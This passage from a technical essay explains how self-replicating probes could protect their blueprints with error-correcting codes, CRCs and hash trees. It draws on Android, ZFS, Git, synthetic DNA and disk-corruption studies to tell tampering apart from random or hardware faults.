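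Android phones combine such a tree with error correction. Tolvanen (2016), an engineer on the project, explains that Android 7.0 rejects any system block whose hash fails, so one accidentally damaged byte could make a whole block unusable. The engineers therefore added a Reed-Solomon code with two extra bytes for every 253. By itself, this code can repair one wrong byte in each group of 255, because it must locate the error as well as correct it. The hash tree identifies the bad blocks, and Android takes each byte of a group from a different block. Together, this locates the wrong bytes, so the code can repair two per group. On a two-gigabyte partition, it can restore 4,146 consecutive damaged blocks, about 16 megabytes, using 0.8% extra storage.

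A probe could do the same by sending any block that fails its hash back to the error-correcting code. If the probe knew where the errors were, the spacecraft code with 32 extra symbols could repair 32 damaged symbols instead of 16. The probe would then hash the block again to check the repair, as Linux does.

### Why two codes may not raise the Hamming distance

A check that catches two flips and another that catches five do not necessarily catch seven together. Koopman and colleagues found no evidence that using several codes over the same data increases the Hamming distance, and a small example shows why it may not. The CRC generators 1011 and 1101 both divide 10000001, so both CRCs miss two flips that are seven places apart. In data of eight bits or more, the Hamming distance therefore stays at 2 even when both CRCs are used. The second CRC does help against random data, reducing the share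 of errors missed from about one in 8 to one in 64.

An exception is to combine a code on each small piece of data with another over all the pieces. ARINC-629, an aviation network standard, adds a parity bit to every 16-bit word and allows a simple addition checksum over the whole message. Each check alone can miss two flipped bits. The smallest error that passes both flips two bits in one word, which keeps that word's parity the same, and two in another, which keeps the total the same, so the Hamming distance is 4.

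The CRC and the hash cover the same bits within one block of the blueprint, so detection is still proven only for errors of up to five flipped bits. A six-flip error that is a multiple of the CRC's generator polynomial passes the CRC. The probe then relies on the hash, which would miss such an error about once in 10⁷⁷ cases under the random-function model.

### File systems, Git and synthetic DNA

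The ZFS file system lets users choose between the two kinds of check. According to OpenZFS's *Checksums and Their Use in ZFS*, the default is Fletcher-4, except for deduplicated data, where it is SHA-256. Deduplication stores identical blocks only once and uses their check values to recognize them. Someone who could construct two different blocks with the same check value might make ZFS keep one and discard the other.

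Both check values are 256 bits long. In *The Fletcher Checksums in ZFS*, Somers (2013) shows that Fletcher-4 catches every error confined to three 32-bit words, and estimates that two unrelated 128-kilobyte blocks share a value with probability 5×10⁻⁶⁷. This is ample protection against accidental corruption. But Fletcher-4 is linear, and Somers gives an example of four changes that cancel out, which an attacker could apply to many different blocks.

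Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their software, names each stored file by its hash digest. A directory record lists the digests of its files, and each saved version contains the digests of the top directory and the previous version. Anyone who knows the latest digest can therefore verify the entire history. Git has traditionally used SHA-1, despite its known collisions, and also supports SHA-256. A new digest shows that the project has changed but not whether anyone authorized the change, so some developers also sign their versions.

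Synthetic DNA is closer to a replicator's blueprint, because cells copy it with occasional mutations and someone may alter it on purpose. In *Synthesizing DNA Molecules with Identity-based Digital Signatures to Prevent Malicious Tampering*, Kar, Ray and colleagues write a digital signature into the molecule. A single harmless mutation or misread letter would make the signature fail verification, so the scheme also uses an error-correcting code, as *That's My DNA* notes.

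*Cryptographic approaches to authenticating synthetic DNA sequences* (Berezin, Peccoud and colleagues) explains that digital signatures let anyone verify that a sequence is unmodified. Unlike a plain digest, a signature can safely be kept with the data it protects. A cell divides without checking the signature, so a change is found only when a laboratory reads the DNA, whereas a probe can check its blueprint before every replication.

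### What a pattern of failures suggests

No single check shows why a block changed, because a digest looks equally random after any change. The combined results are more informative, provided the hash covers the block's data but not its CRC.

| CRC | Hash | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Random damage |
| Passes | Fails | Something matched or recomputed the CRC |
| Fails | Passes | Damage to the CRC itself |
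| Passes | Passes | A sound block, unless the checker is faulty or compromised |

Damage to the CRC alone should be rare. *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2024) notes that when data and checksum disagree, the data is more likely to be corrupted because it is larger. Here the data is about a thousand times as large as the CRC.

The case where the CRC passes and the hash fails seems to point to tampering. To estimate how strongly, suppose that a block has changed, that there is one tampering for every million random corruptions, and that half of tamperers fix the CRC. A scrambled block passes a 32-bit CRC with probability 2⁻³². By Bayes' rule, the odds of tampering are

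(1 / 1,000,000) × (0.5 / 2⁻³²) ≈ 2,100 to 1

If the CRC fails as well, the same assumptions make random corruption about two million times as likely as tampering.

The 2,100 to 1 ratio holds only if there are just two possible causes. Storage hardware can also write a valid block to the wrong place, or fail to write a new block and leave the old one there. If each CRC is stored with its block, the CRC check passes in both cases.

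### Wrong blocks with valid check values

Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, measured how often this happens in 1.53 million hard disks over 41 months. The disks were in systems made by the storage company NetApp. Checksums failed on 3,855 of them. Because the systems also stored each block's identity, they found 365 disks that returned blocks that passed their checksums but belonged to a different file or position, or were out of date. The true number may be higher, since the systems checked identities only when somebody read a file.

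That is roughly one disk with wrong but valid blocks for every ten with failed checksums. If the same ratio held for a probe's blocks, and there were one tampering per million random corruptions, there would be 100,000 lost or misplaced blocks for each tampering. All 100,000 would pass the CRC, and so would half of the tamperings. The odds would then be about 200,000 to 1 against tampering. Tampering would be the more likely explanation only if such storage faults were rarer than one per two million random corruptions.

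The number of disks affected is only a rough guide to the number of blocks affected, and these disks are old. But the problem has continued in newer hardware. *A Study of SSD Reliability in Large Scale Enterprise Storage Deployments* (Maneas, Mahdaviani and colleagues, 2020) examined almost 1.4 million of NetApp's solid-state drives and found that suspected lost writes accounted for 13.5% of replacements, or about one drive in 4,300 each year. NetApp detects them with a signature in each block that includes a version number, but the fault may lie outside the drive.

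The faulty processors described earlier can cause the same pattern. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in a thousand processors in Google's data centres silently produces wrong results. Among the faulty processors tested, the median rate was about one wrong output every 1,200 hours. If such a processor corrupted a block and then recomputed its CRC, the CRC would match the corrupted data. The processor could also miscalculate a digest, so a probe should repeat a failed hash check on another processor before drawing any conclusion.

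Designers can remove much of this ambiguity. If the probe copies the original CRCs and never recomputes them, a block that a processor has corrupted will fail its CRC. If the CRC also covers the block's number and version, the probe can detect misplaced and outdated blocks by comparing the number and version with the values it expects. Some disks already do something similar. *Data Integrity*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a format that adds a checksum and a counter to each sector and, in some versions, a check on its location.

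If a bad block's digest matches the one stored in the hash tree for another position, the block is an unaltered original in the wrong place. This makes a storage fault more likely, though a tamperer might also have swapped the blocks.

### Tamperers who imitate noise

The assumption that half of tamperers fix the CRC is also unreliable, because tamperers can choose whether to fix it. Someone who knows that a valid CRC arouses suspicion could leave it invalid and flip some other bits at random to make the change look like radiation damage.

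The copy would still fail the hash check. The tamperer would gain only the chance to go unnoticed and try again, or to waste the probe's time with repeated copying. Even so, a probe should never build from a blueprint that fails the founding digest, even if the diagnosis points to an innocent cause.

Noise can also look deliberate. On the disks that Bairavasundaram and colleagues studied, bad blocks were often next to each other, and a few disks had runs of a thousand or more. In one disk model, the same block numbers failed on many disks in different systems, probably because of a bug in the hardware or its built-in software. If the same block failed in probes light years apart, a shared design fault could explain it as well as a coordinated attack could.

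### Comparing the block with a good copy

Comparing the blueprint with an intact copy shows exactly which bits changed. *On DNA Signatures, Their Dual-Use Potential for GMO Counterfeiting* discusses the same method for engineered plasmids, small rings of DNA that a laboratory can read in full and compare with an authenticated record.

Independent bit flips are scattered and mostly have no common effect, while deliberate changes are more likely to work together. In the toy blueprint, the tamperer changes the filler only to keep the sum at 51. In a real blueprint, the equivalent would be a working change to the limit on offspring, together with 32 altered bits of filler that restore the CRC.

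A small change can be strong evidence of tampering if it is in the right place. Suppose 100 of the eight billion bits would each remove a limit on replication if flipped, and tamperers always flip one of these. A random flip hits one of the 100 with a probability of about one in 80 million. If the CRC has failed, the odds start at two million to one in favor of random corruption. Finding that the only change is one of these flips shifts the odds to about 40 to one in favor of tampering.

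This works only if the designers list the dangerous bits before launch, because an investigator who looks for a purpose afterwards can probably find one for many harmless flips.

Failing to reproduce a fault is weak evidence of tampering. Mitra and colleagues report that manufacturers could not reproduce the wrong behaviour in 36% of the suspect chips Google returned to them, even though Google had selected those chips as worth investigating.

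### Choosing a response

Once the probe has rejected the copy, the likely cause determines how much it can still trust the source.

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The code repairs the block and the hash passes | Random corruption | Use the block and record the error |
| CRC and hash fail, with scattered flips | Random corruption | Recopy the block and check it again |
| Failures keep returning in the same place | Failing hardware, or someone imitating it | Copy from another source to other memory |
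| CRC passes, and the block belongs elsewhere or to an older version | Lost or misplaced write | Rewrite the block and read it back; retire the memory if it recurs |
| CRC passes, and the change is coherent | Tampering | Quarantine the source and keep the altered copy for study |
| Every block matches the stored tree, but the root doesn't match the founding digest | A replaced tree or a damaged founding digest | Build nothing until other copies of the digest settle which |

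The number of failures matters as well as their type. Koopman and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many detected errors to expect, and no longer trusting a source that greatly exceeds this number, because some of its errors are probably going undetected. For example, a bit error rate of 10⁻⁹ should produce about eight wrong bits in a copy before correction. If a copy has 80, something other than the expected noise is responsible, even if the code repairs them all.

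To find the source of an error, the probe can check the blueprint at each stage of copying: when the parent reads it, after it crosses the cable, and after the offspring stores it. If the blueprint passes at the first stage and fails at the second, the cable or the circuits at either end are at fault. The Linux documentation lists being able to locate a fault this way as an advantage of letting every device between a program and its disk verify the data.

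Quarantine is hardest when the source is the parent. In a data centre, an operator can replace a suspect drive, and NetApp recommended doing so after the first misplaced or lost write. A parent probe alone in a solar system has no operator, and the nearest independent copy of the blueprint may be light years away. If all its stored copies fail and it can't repair them, it should stop reproducing, even though the programme loses one line of probes. But a compromised parent may not stop, and the quarantine then depends on the offspring or another probe refusing the blueprint.
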